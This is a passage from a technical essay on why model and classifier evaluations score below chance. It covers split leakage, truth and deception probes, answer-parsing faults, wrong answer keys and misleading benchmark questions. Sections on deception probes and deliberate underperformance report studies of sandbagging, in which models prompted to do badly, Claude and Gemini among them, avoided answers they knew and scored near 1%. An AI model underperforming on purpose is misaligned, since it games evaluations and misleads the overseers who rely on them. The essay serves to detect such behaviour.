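*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used a design that addresses both problems. For each task and number of examples, the researchers prepared ten fixed sets of examples and used all ten with every question, then reported the average accuracy and how much it varied. They kept the test images out of the pool of examples and balanced the labels in each set when possible.

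Balancing the labels is especially important when the fixed examples are taken out of the test set. Suppose an evaluator takes five random items from a balanced set of 20, uses them as examples for every question and scores the model on the other 15. If three of the examples are positive, only seven of the remaining items are positive, so a model that always predicts the examples' majority label scores 46.7%. With four positive examples it scores 40%, and with five it scores 33.3%. The average over all possible choices of examples is 44.4%, the same as when the harness draws new examples for each question. Using two positive and two negative examples would leave eight of each in the test set and remove the bias.

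## Probes and classifiers trained on small labelled sets

A linear probe learns its task entirely from its training items, while a language model can perform a task without using the examples in its prompt. How an evaluator splits the data therefore matters more for a probe than for a prompted model.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They gave each statement to a Llama 2 model and recorded its activations at the full stop. Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes,

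θ = μ_true − μ_false,

and labels a new statement "true" if its activations lie further than average in the direction θ. One of their datasets has only 354 statements, while the activations of a large Llama model have 8,192 values at each position.

The probes were trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, so the training and test sets can be dependent because their statements share content. The dataset about cities has one true and one false statement for each city, so for about 80% of the test statements, the statement about the same city with the opposite label is in the training set. The dataset of statements like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contains every ordered pair of 45 numbers, so it also contains each statement with the numbers swapped and the opposite label.

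Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the wording of these statements, without a language model. The classifiers got 99% of the "larger than" statements right because the number words reveal the answer, and the mirror images did not visibly lower the score. On the city statements, where the wording reveals little, they scored 46%, and on negated versions of the same statements they scored 45%. Splitting pairs between the training and test sets would push scores below 50%, but both 95% confidence intervals (40–52% and 39–50%) include 50%, so noise could also explain the scores.

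### Statements containing "not"

Clear below-chance scores appear when researchers test a probe on a different dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using statements about several topics. They tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so chance was about 50%.

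| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, broader training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, broader training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

Five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50% before the broader training. Separated pairs are an unlikely cause, because Levinstein and Herrmann had left the topic of the test statements out of the training set. The broader training added the original version of every test statement, which has the opposite label, along with negated statements from the other topic. If separated pairs had been the main problem, adding the originals should have lowered the scores, but all six rose.

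Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may detect a feature such as close association rather than truth. Paris and France are closely associated, so "Paris is in France" is both true and a likely sentence. "Paris is not in France" has the same association but is false. The probability that Llama 2 70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 in the city dataset and at −0.63 in the negated version.

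A small calculation shows when this reverses a probe. Suppose the activations represent truth in one direction and association in another, at right angles to it. In the training set, the averages of the true and false statements are D_t apart in the truth direction and D_a apart in the association direction. The probe θ combines the two differences. Negation reverses the relation between association and truth, so the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements is

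D_t² + D_a² on the original statements, and

D_t² − D_a² on the negated ones.

If association separates the classes more strongly than truth does, the probe works well on its own dataset but ranks the negated statements backwards. Adding affirmative statements would not help, because association predicts truth among them. Nor would a different split, because the original dataset contains no negated statements. But in a training set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the association differences cancel out. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets.

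They also trained probes on text that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes could identify true statements in datasets where true statements were likely, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were unlikely.

### When the new dataset repeats the old one

A new dataset can share content with the training set. The negated city dataset repeats every city and country pair from the original with the label reversed. One of Garg's wording-only classifiers, based on decision trees, scored 35% on the negated statements after training on the originals. Garg attributes this to the classifier having memorised the pairs with their original labels. A linear classifier, which had learned almost nothing from the wording, scored 47%.

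Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 75% on this test with Llama 2 13B and 37% with the 70B model. The 37% could reflect memorised pairs, an association feature or both. When the probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, they scored 7% and 55% respectively, while Garg's wording-only classifier scored 0%. A large first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false, so a rule based on the numbers that is right for one kind of statement is wrong for the other.

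Sharing facts between the training and test sets does not alone determine a probe's score. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had an AUROC of 0.5 or lower on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but above 0.5 on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Both models were tested on the same facts, so the difference must come from how the models represent them. An evaluator who wants to rule out memorised pairs can leave the test facts out of training, as Levinstein and Herrmann did.

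Some probes cannot show a reversal. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, by looking for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Training does not identify which side means "true", so the evaluator uses whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, and the score cannot fall below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes of this kind scored between 50% and 57%, mostly because they had learned to detect the negation.

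### Deception probes

Later work looks for deception in a model's own replies. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested them in more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading. A post about this work, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B.

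*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a blog post, describes a similar test on five smaller models with one to nine billion parameters. The test used three of the original datasets, which have 171 to 932 dialogues each. When training and test dialogues came from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In the 30 tests where they came from different datasets, the mean was 0.468, and 11 of the scores were below 0.5.

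The lowest scores came from probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AUROCs for the five models ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so sampling noise cannot explain why they are so far below the chance level of 0.5. All five models processed the same replies, written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so the result may be specific to this pair of datasets. The role-playing dialogues are free text and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers, and the blogger suggests the probes may have learned features of style or format. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which the post cites, found cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147.

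Reversing the role-playing probes would have raised their AUROCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84. But an evaluator needs labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them, and the reversed probes would fail on the role-playing dialogues.

A reversal can also happen when the label's meaning changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the prompt asks a model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements under this prompt as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these items had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The training labels had taught the probe to treat some true statements as lies, which helps explain the low score.

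Ying and colleagues' probes had AUROCs above 0.95 under five-fold cross-validation within a single dataset. The researchers had generated many of the statements in true and false pairs. If the folds separated some pairs, the effect was small compared with the signal. A probe trained on all the datasets also did well on each of them, so there was a direction that worked for every dataset.

They could predict how well a probe would transfer from the geometry of the activations. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and activations in the test set with covariance matrix Σ, they calculated

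w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

When w_A comes from the old dataset and w_B from the new one, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. A correlation near zero suggests an AUROC near 0.5, while a strong negative correlation suggests a reversal, with an AUROC below 0.5.

Most probes that transfer poorly lose accuracy without falling below chance. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new datasets, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for probes trained and tested on those datasets with five-fold cross-validation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85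 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models. The features these detectors relied on had become less informative but had not consistently reversed.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, created reversals on purpose. In one of their datasets, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will therefore prefer the false answer. Two other datasets set truth against the likelihood of the answer and against the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one of the three.

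### Small safety classifiers

Many small safety classifiers are trained on transcripts. In a case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each item is a question with a model's reply, and the label records whether the model lied. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie if the prompt had told the model to deceive and the model normally gets that question right. If the dataset also includes the honest answer to the same question, a random split can put one answer in the training set and the other in the test set, as with minimal pairs.

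The researchers trained a separate probe for each language model. This avoids a problem that *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, found in classifiers that used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text). The classifiers caught 89% of the deceptive replies when replies from several models were mixed together, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive replies came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a reply, much as the EEG classifier had learned to recognise people.

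The 2% is the share of deceptive replies that the classifiers flagged. A classifier that almost never flags anything will score close to zero on this measure, so 2% is not necessarily below chance. That depends on how many honest replies the classifiers also flagged.

### Text-embedding benchmarks

Benchmarks for embedding models also fit small classifiers. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual version of the widely used MTEB benchmark, samples 8 to 16 training texts for each label, fits a logistic regression to their embeddings and scores it on a test set. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) still describes MTEB classification as logistic regression, while *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier.

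Taking the same number of training texts per label keeps the class balance constant, which prevents the bias that leave-one-out causes in a pooled AUROC. Some fixed-total dependence remains if a dataset has only a test set, because MMTEB then sets part of it aside for training. Suppose two classes have the same average on some feature over all their texts. If the training set takes 8 of 24 texts per class, any difference between the class averages in training reappears in the test set with the opposite sign and half the size. If it takes 8 of 1,000, the test difference is less than 1% as large as the training difference, so the effect will be negligible on most benchmarks.

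Duplicates and texts from the same source can still fall on both sides of the train-test split, which affects a nearest-neighbour classifier most directly. A training set of eight texts per label can also be unrepresentative by chance, causing the classifier to learn the wrong rule. *The Scandinavian Embedding Benchmarks* (2024) reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with new random samples of 16 texts per label.

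### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. A simple method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that models are better at predicting texts they were trained on. Evaluators test such methods on a set of known members and a set of non-members, and calculate an AUROC with the members as the positive class.

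Many of these methods apply a fixed formula and train no classifier, so no train-test split can cause a below-chance score. Memorisation is also an unlikely cause. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) sorted texts into five levels of difficulty and found that training on a text raised the model's probabilities at every level. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 would therefore suggest that the non-members were easier to predict for some other reason, such as simpler or more repetitive wording.

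The effect of such differences can be large. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared methods on matched texts and on sets in which members and non-members also differed in other ways. On a collection of mathematical web pages, these differences raised the AUROC of a method based on predictability by 0.29 and lowered that of another method, which also accounts for how far a text can be compressed, by 0.31. A drop of that size would take a method that scored 0.5 on matched texts down to 0.19.

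*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC of 1.0 for distinguishing recordings from two sources. All the recordings were in the training data, so the score could only reflect differences between the sources. For a method with a fixed formula, swapping which source counts as "members" would change the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.

Evaluators can check for differences between members and non-members without running the language model. *SoK* (2024) trained a classifier on word counts from 80% of the documents in each dataset and tested it on the rest. The classifier found a significant difference between members and non-members in every released dataset whose creators had collected them after the fact. If a dataset contains several extracts from each book, and each book is entirely a member or a non-member, random splitting will raise the classifier's score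 because extracts from the same book can appear in both the training and test sets.

Scores close to 0.5 are common for a different reason. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a model retains little of a text it sees once among a huge number of others, and that members and non-members often overlap in wording. When the signal is this weak, small differences between the two sets can push the score above or below 0.5.

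### Within one dataset and across two

The probe for conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory stopped scoring far below chance once the researchers kept both versions of each example on the same side of the train-test split. But splitting the role-playing dialogues differently would probably not correct the role-playing probes' reversal on sandbagging, because those probes already ranked held-out role-playing dialogues well.

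Random folds from one dataset should have roughly the same relation between features and labels. If a probe repeatedly scores below chance on such folds, by more than noise explains, the evaluator should first check for matched features, fixed class counts, or pairs split between training and test folds. In a separate dataset, the relation between features and labels may differ. If a probe does well on held-out items from its own dataset but scores below chance on a new one that doesn't reuse the training items, a change in that relation is the more likely explanation.

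Cross-validation that holds out whole topics or sources keeps related items together, but it also makes each fold a small transfer test. If one topic scores far below chance while the others score well, the learned feature may have a different meaning in that topic. If every topic scores below chance, a more plausible cause is a design that balances some feature across topics, like the trial order in the brain scans.

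## Below-chance scores that do not come from the split

A frozen language model that answers questions without few-shot examples has no training folds, but it can still score below chance. The harness may misread its answers or compare them with a faulty key, or the evaluator may assume the wrong chance level. The benchmark may also consist of questions that models tend to get wrong, or the model may avoid right answers on purpose. Most of these causes leave evidence in the item-level results, which record the model's answer to each question.

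### Unreadable and misread answers

Many harnesses search a model's reply for an answer letter and mark the item wrong if they don't find one. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option test, and the harness finds no letter in 40% of its replies. The model gets a quarter of the other 60% right, so it scores 15%, ten points below chance.

If the harness can parse a share r of the replies and the model gets a share a of those right, the score is r·a. Even a model that gets 80% of its parsed replies right will score below 25% if the harness can parse fewer than 31% of its replies.

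*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model, scored 1.0% on a set of multiple-choice questions where the median for other models was 91.9%. The prompt told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", and Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions. Its score means it gave five correct answers, about half of its ten non-empty replies. Gemma-4 instead copied the placeholder and repeated "ANSWER: X" until it reached the length limit. A better pattern for extracting answers would not have helped either model, because these replies contained no answer.

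Failed answer extraction is easy to see when the harness stores the letter it extracted, because most of the items marked wrong have no letter. For this reason, *OpenTWBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, publishes the share of readable answers next to each accuracy. The same model scored 20.8% when the harness searched free-form replies for a letter and 93.9% on the same questions when the harness required the model to put its letter in a box.

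A scorer that fails to extract a model's answers can push its score below chance. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared a pattern-matching scorer with a language model judge on 36 open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, the scorer failed to extract 97.6% of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers. The model could therefore score at most 2.4%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, but its accuracy was about 30% when scored by the judge.

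On ARC-Easy, the scorer extracted an answer from nearly every SmolLM-2 1.7B reply, but its accuracy figure for the model was 79.2 points lower than the judge's. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the scorer's figure was at most 20.8%. The scorer failed to match the extracted answers with the key, which can happen when a model adds words to the answer letter.

A scorer can also extract the wrong letter. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used the last option the model mentioned, so it marked a model wrong for giving the right answer and then explaining why the other options were wrong. In one comparison, this gave a model with shorter replies a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. A perfect model that always explained its answers in this way would score 0%, and because the extracted letters would look like ordinary wrong answers, the fault would be visible only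 in the full replies.

Rescoring stored replies shows how much of a low score comes from the scorer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), scores on ARC-Challenge fell sharply when the researchers asked five models to reason before answering. Their scorer accepted a reply only if it or its last line began with the right letter. When they instead searched the same replies for a letter standing on its own, the models scored 47.2–71.2%, all above the chance level of 25%. The models had scored 73.4–89.0% without the instruction to reason, so the scorer may not have caused the whole drop.

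For multiple-choice tasks, a harness can be set to pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this, the 36 models averaged 25.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, which is almost exactly chance. They averaged 31.8% when they could write out their reasoning. The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* recommends checking this setting first when a score looks odd, and applying the chat template if an instruction-trained model does worse than expected.

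Evaluators also differ in how they treat unreadable answers. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tries several looser search patterns and scores the answer as zero if they all fail. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable answers from the score. The random guesser with 40% unreadable replies would score 15% under the first policy and 25% under the second.

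These faults can be rare in a careful evaluation. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks and classified 5,823 failed attempts. Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, refusals 3%, replies cut off at the length limit 2% and harness errors 0.1%.

### Shifted, reversed and wrong answer keys

If the answer key is systematically wrong, better models can get lower scores. Suppose the key for a four-option test is off by one letter because one file numbers the options from 0 and another from 1. A model that is right 90% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, will match the shifted key on only 3.3% of questions, while a model that guesses at random will still score about 25%. In the item-level results, the better model's answer is nearly always one letter away from the key.

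Reversing an answer key does not always push the score below chance. In *Why are some NLI models giving logits in opposite positions*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 33%, about what guessing would give, and rose to 99% after the user swapped the labels for "follows" and "contradicts". The "neither" label had the same number in both numbering schemes, so the model's correct answers on that third of the items still counted. With only the two swapped classes, the accuracy would have been close to 0%.

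More often, an answer key is wrong only for scattered items. If it is wrong for 5% of them, a perfect model still scores 95%, so these errors can't take a strong model's total below chance, but they can change rankings near the top. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second highest among the models compared on the maths benchmark GSM8K after the flawed questions were revised.

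On the affected items themselves, strong models do worse than weak ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search for wrong keys in seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Item response theory describes how the probability of a right answer to an item depends on ability:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better, because this meant that stronger models were less likely to match the answer key.

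GPT-5.4 labeled the answer keys wrong for 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal. It used the judgments of several strong models, so some agreement with a method based on strong models' answers is expected.

Low scores are normal on mislabelled items, so an unusually high score on them is a sign of possible contamination. Land and Bikel also compared reward models, which rate replies and help to train other models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for the other reward models. They suggest that it may have trained on benchmark data or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

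### The wrong chance level

A score can also be correct but look too low because the evaluator compares it with the wrong number. Let p_c be the share of questions whose right answer is c, and q_c the share of questions to which a model answers c. If the model's answers have nothing to do with the questions, its expected score is

p_1·q_1 + p_2·q_2 + … + p_k·q_k.

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) points out that a model that ignores the questions must score, on average, between the smallest and the largest share of any answer in the key. When all k answers are equally common, both limits are 1/k. But if 80% of the answers to a yes-or-no test are "yes", such a model can score anything from 20% to 80%. If it answered "no" five times out of six, it would score about 30%, far below 50%. The sign of this is a lopsided set of answers, with the model right on most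 of the "no" items and wrong on most of the "yes" items.

The chance level also depends on the number of right options. If a four-option question asks for all the right answers and at least one is right, a random choice among the 15 possible replies succeeds 6.7% of the time. If two of the four options are right and the model has to name only one, guessing succeeds 50% of the time. A score of 25% would be well above chance on the first test and well below it on the second.

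A score on open-ended questions can resemble guessing by coincidence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.2% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. But GSM8K answers are numbers, so guessing would score almost zero. The strict scorer had rejected 617 answers because of their format, such as "$18" instead of "18". A more flexible scorer gave 56.6% on the same output.

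Changing the format of a question changes its chance level. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, originally marked some free-text answers wrong because their wording differed from the answer key. Its developers replaced these fields with lists of options, which raised the chance level from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. On one converted question, the number of models that answered correctly without seeing the policy rose from 0 to 27 out of 28. The models may have already known the answer, or the list may have made the question easier. An evaluator who applied the new chance level to the old score would wrongly conclude that the models scored below chance.

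### Answer position

A model that favors certain answer letters can score lower if those letters are rarely correct. Suppose D is the right answer to only 15% of the questions on a four-option test. A model that always answers D will score 15%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), Llama-3-8B strongly favoured one answer position when prompted to underperform. The test had 2,000 questions with ten options each, and Cacioli rotated the options so that the right answers changed position. The model chose E about half of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

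The total score did not fall below the 10% chance level because the right answers were spread over all ten letters. If nearly all of them had been at A, the score would probably have been about 4%. When the prompt asked for honest answers, rotating the options made no significant difference to any of the three models Cacioli tested, so answer position alone is unlikely to explain a very low score from models like these.

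A model that favours certain answer letters will show a large difference in accuracy between questions with different correct letters. Randomising the order of the options removes the effect on the average score, because a model that chooses by letter alone will then be right 1/k of the time, where k is the number of options.

### Questions that models tend to get wrong

Benchmark designers sometimes select questions because models fail them. If they keep only the questions that one model answered wrongly, that model scores 0% on the new benchmark, while random guessing scores 25% if each question has four options. Other models that make similar errors will also score below chance, although they might do well on the full set of questions.

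Selecting the questions that a model fails also collects faulty ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It will be marked wrong on about 97 of the sound questions and 29 of the faulty ones. A benchmark made from these failures will have wrong keys for 23% of its questions, compared with 3% in the original set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this kind of increase in image benchmarks, including ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers get wrong.

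Adversarial filtering applies the same idea to the wrong options. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The test's designers generated wrong endings by machine and kept those that fooled a classifier. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) argues that the benchmark has serious faults and does not measure common sense accurately, and offers a corrected subset called GoldenSwag.

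Designers can also choose questions that many people get wrong because they hold a false belief. A model that imitates human writing may then do worse than random guessing. TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 such questions, covering misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. The best model at the time gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the multiple-choice version, no model did significantly better than guessing.

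Those results are out of date. The 36 open models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested averaged 51.6% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, well above chance. Many are small, with as few as 135 million parameters, and none has more than 70 billion. The average was 33.2% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options instead of taking the answer from the model's reply, so a low score on this benchmark can also come partly from how the harness obtains the answer.

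The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that began in 2022, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task consisted of ordinary questions with "not" added. A model too weak to understand a two-option question would guess and score 50%. A stronger model that knew the answer to 80% of the original questions but overlooked the "not" would score 20%. A model that noticed the "not" could score well above 50%.

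Google researchers then tested larger models and had results for all eleven tasks by 2023. Performance still declined steadily with model size on only four of them. On six others, it fell and then rose. A below-chance score on such a task can therefore reflect partial competence, and it may disappear in a better model without any change to the benchmark.

On a misleading question, the item-level results tend to show different models choosing the same tempting wrong option. Scattered wrong keys can produce the same pattern, because the models agree on an option that the key counts as wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows two questions from MMLU on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. Statistics like these can pick out suspicious questions, but someone who knows the subject has to read each one to decide whether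 the question is misleading or the key is wrong.

### Deliberate underperformance

Psychologists have long used below-chance scores to detect people who pretend to have an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes the forced-choice test, in which a person repeatedly chooses between a right and a wrong alternative. A person who cannot tell them apart should be right about half the time, but one who is only pretending may score well below half by recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

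In *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) used this reasoning with a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. In each of more than ten trials, Tsuji showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

That calculation rules out guessing but not a mistaken rule. If the less valuable set always contained more coins, a person who judged value by counting coins would also be wrong every time. A question built around a misconception has the same effect on a language model, because the writer has included a wrong answer that an imitator of human writing will choose. The design of the questions then makes the model's answers depend on the right answers, even if the model knows none of them.

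*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* reports a clearer case. The researchers told several commercial models to underperform on four-option reasoning questions, with target scores from 80% down to 20%. The least common correct option was the answer to 23.7% of the questions, so a model that ignored the questions should not have scored much below that. Claude scored 96.8% without the instruction and 98.0% when asked for 60%, but 1.2% when asked for 20%. Gemini also fell to 1.2%.

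The result is close to what Claude would score by systematically avoiding answers it knew. If Claude knew the answers to a share K of the questions and guessed on the rest, its normal score would be K + (1 − K)/4. A score of 96.8% implies that K is about 95.7%. If it avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the rest, it would score (1 − K)/4, or about 1.1%.

A faulty key or misleading questions are also unlikely to explain the below-chance scores, because Claude scored high on the same questions with the same key when it was not given the instruction. If the harness could still read the replies, the models must have used information about the right answers to avoid them. The instruction was to do badly, so this does not show that the models intended to deceive on their own initiative.

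Smaller models given similar instructions did not score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three models with about four to eight billion parameters to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected by chance. Two of the models mostly gave the same answers as before, while Llama-3-8B chose the letters E and F more often.

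But when Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% on economics and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0%. Both models could avoid right answers when told how to choose, but did not when told only to do badly.

More detailed instructions did not always help. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) prompted Llama-3-8B to identify the most likely answer and then choose a different one. The model chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance. It gave the same answer when the prompt contained no question.

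A score at or above chance is therefore no evidence that a model is doing its best. Orthey and colleagues note that many people who feign an impairment deliberately answer at random and pass the forced-choice test. A model could likewise deliberately miss only some questions and still score above chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that models that underperformed only on selected items left unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, while models that underperformed on everything mostly did not. When a model avoids correct answers often enough to score below chance, its errors fall mainly on questions it answers correctly under an ordinary prompt.

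Dependence between folds cannot lower the score of a frozen model that is given each question separately. Such a model can still score lower if the grader misreads its replies, the answer key contains errors, the questions are misleading, or the model is instructed to underperform.

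## Tests that tell the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, an evaluator should check that the score is low enough to need one. For a frozen model that answers n independent questions, one formula is enough. If the model guesses and is right on each question with probability p, the probability of k right answers or fewer is

F(k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. On 100 two-option questions, a guessing model gets 40 or fewer right 2.8% of the time.

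The formula fails if the questions are not independent. Suppose the 100 questions are ten paraphrases each of ten originals, and the model answers every paraphrase of an original the same way. It has then made only ten independent guesses, and the probability of scoring 40% or less is 38%.

Evaluators also tend to notice the lowest of many scores. If a model guesses on t separate tasks, the probability that at least one score is k or lower is

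1 − (1 − F(k))ᵗ.

With ten tasks of 100 questions, there is a 25% chance that at least one score is 40% or lower.

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which researchers try many prompts and report the best score. On 100 two-option questions, the best of ten random guessers averages 57.5%, so by symmetry the worst averages 42.5%. The worst of 200 would average about 36%. With more questions, the best and worst scores move much closer to 50%, and with 1,000 it takes over 10,000 guessers before the best averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno searched for the best few-shot examples for six small models on 16 tasks. The best score was above the usual chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those it was no better than the expected best of equally many random guessers.

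The calculation assumes that the guessers are independent. Ten prompts given to the same model on the same questions usually produce many of the same answers, so they are equivalent to fewer than ten independent guessers, and the correction is too strict.

### Why cross-validated scores need another test

A cross-validated score comes from several classifiers whose training sets overlap, so its right and wrong answers are not independent, as a binomial test assumes they are. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the resulting error by classifying random data thousands of times. A binomial test should have found 5% of the scores significantly high. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, it found 8–10% significantly high with one linear classifier and up to 13% with another. With two folds,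 repeated ten times and averaged, it found only 0–1%. The binomial test remains valid when the test set is fully independent of the training set.

Repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not add independent evidence. In *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013) simulated brain scans with no signal and tested each block of recordings ten times. When they counted every test as an independent trial, 16% of the datasets appeared significant. Gorriz (2026) makes the same point about the number of folds in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* If the errors of any two folds have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten folds is only as precise as the average of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent folds.

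These false-alarm rates are for high scores. Noirhomme and colleagues did not test low ones, because they would not have claimed that features with low scores contained information. In one of their analyses of real data, a classifier had to tell 14 people with Parkinson's disease from 15 healthy people, using brain scans made while they imagined standing. Its accuracy was 14%, or about four people out of 29. Random guessing would score that low about five times in 100,000, but Jamalabadi's simulations suggest that very low scores are much more common under cross-validation. Without a null distribution for this analysis, it is hard to say how surprising the 14% was.

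### Shuffling the labels

The permutation null provides that distribution. If the evaluator shuffles the labels and repeats the analysis B times, the p-value for a low score is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at or below the real score) / (1 + B).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Published analyses usually count the shuffled scores at or above the real one, so a below-chance score gets a p-value close to 1. For example, Noirhomme and colleagues report a p-value of 0.94 for a brain-injured patient whose recordings gave 6% accuracy, where chance was 25%. The same patient's 14 trials had given 50% accuracy under leave-one-out.

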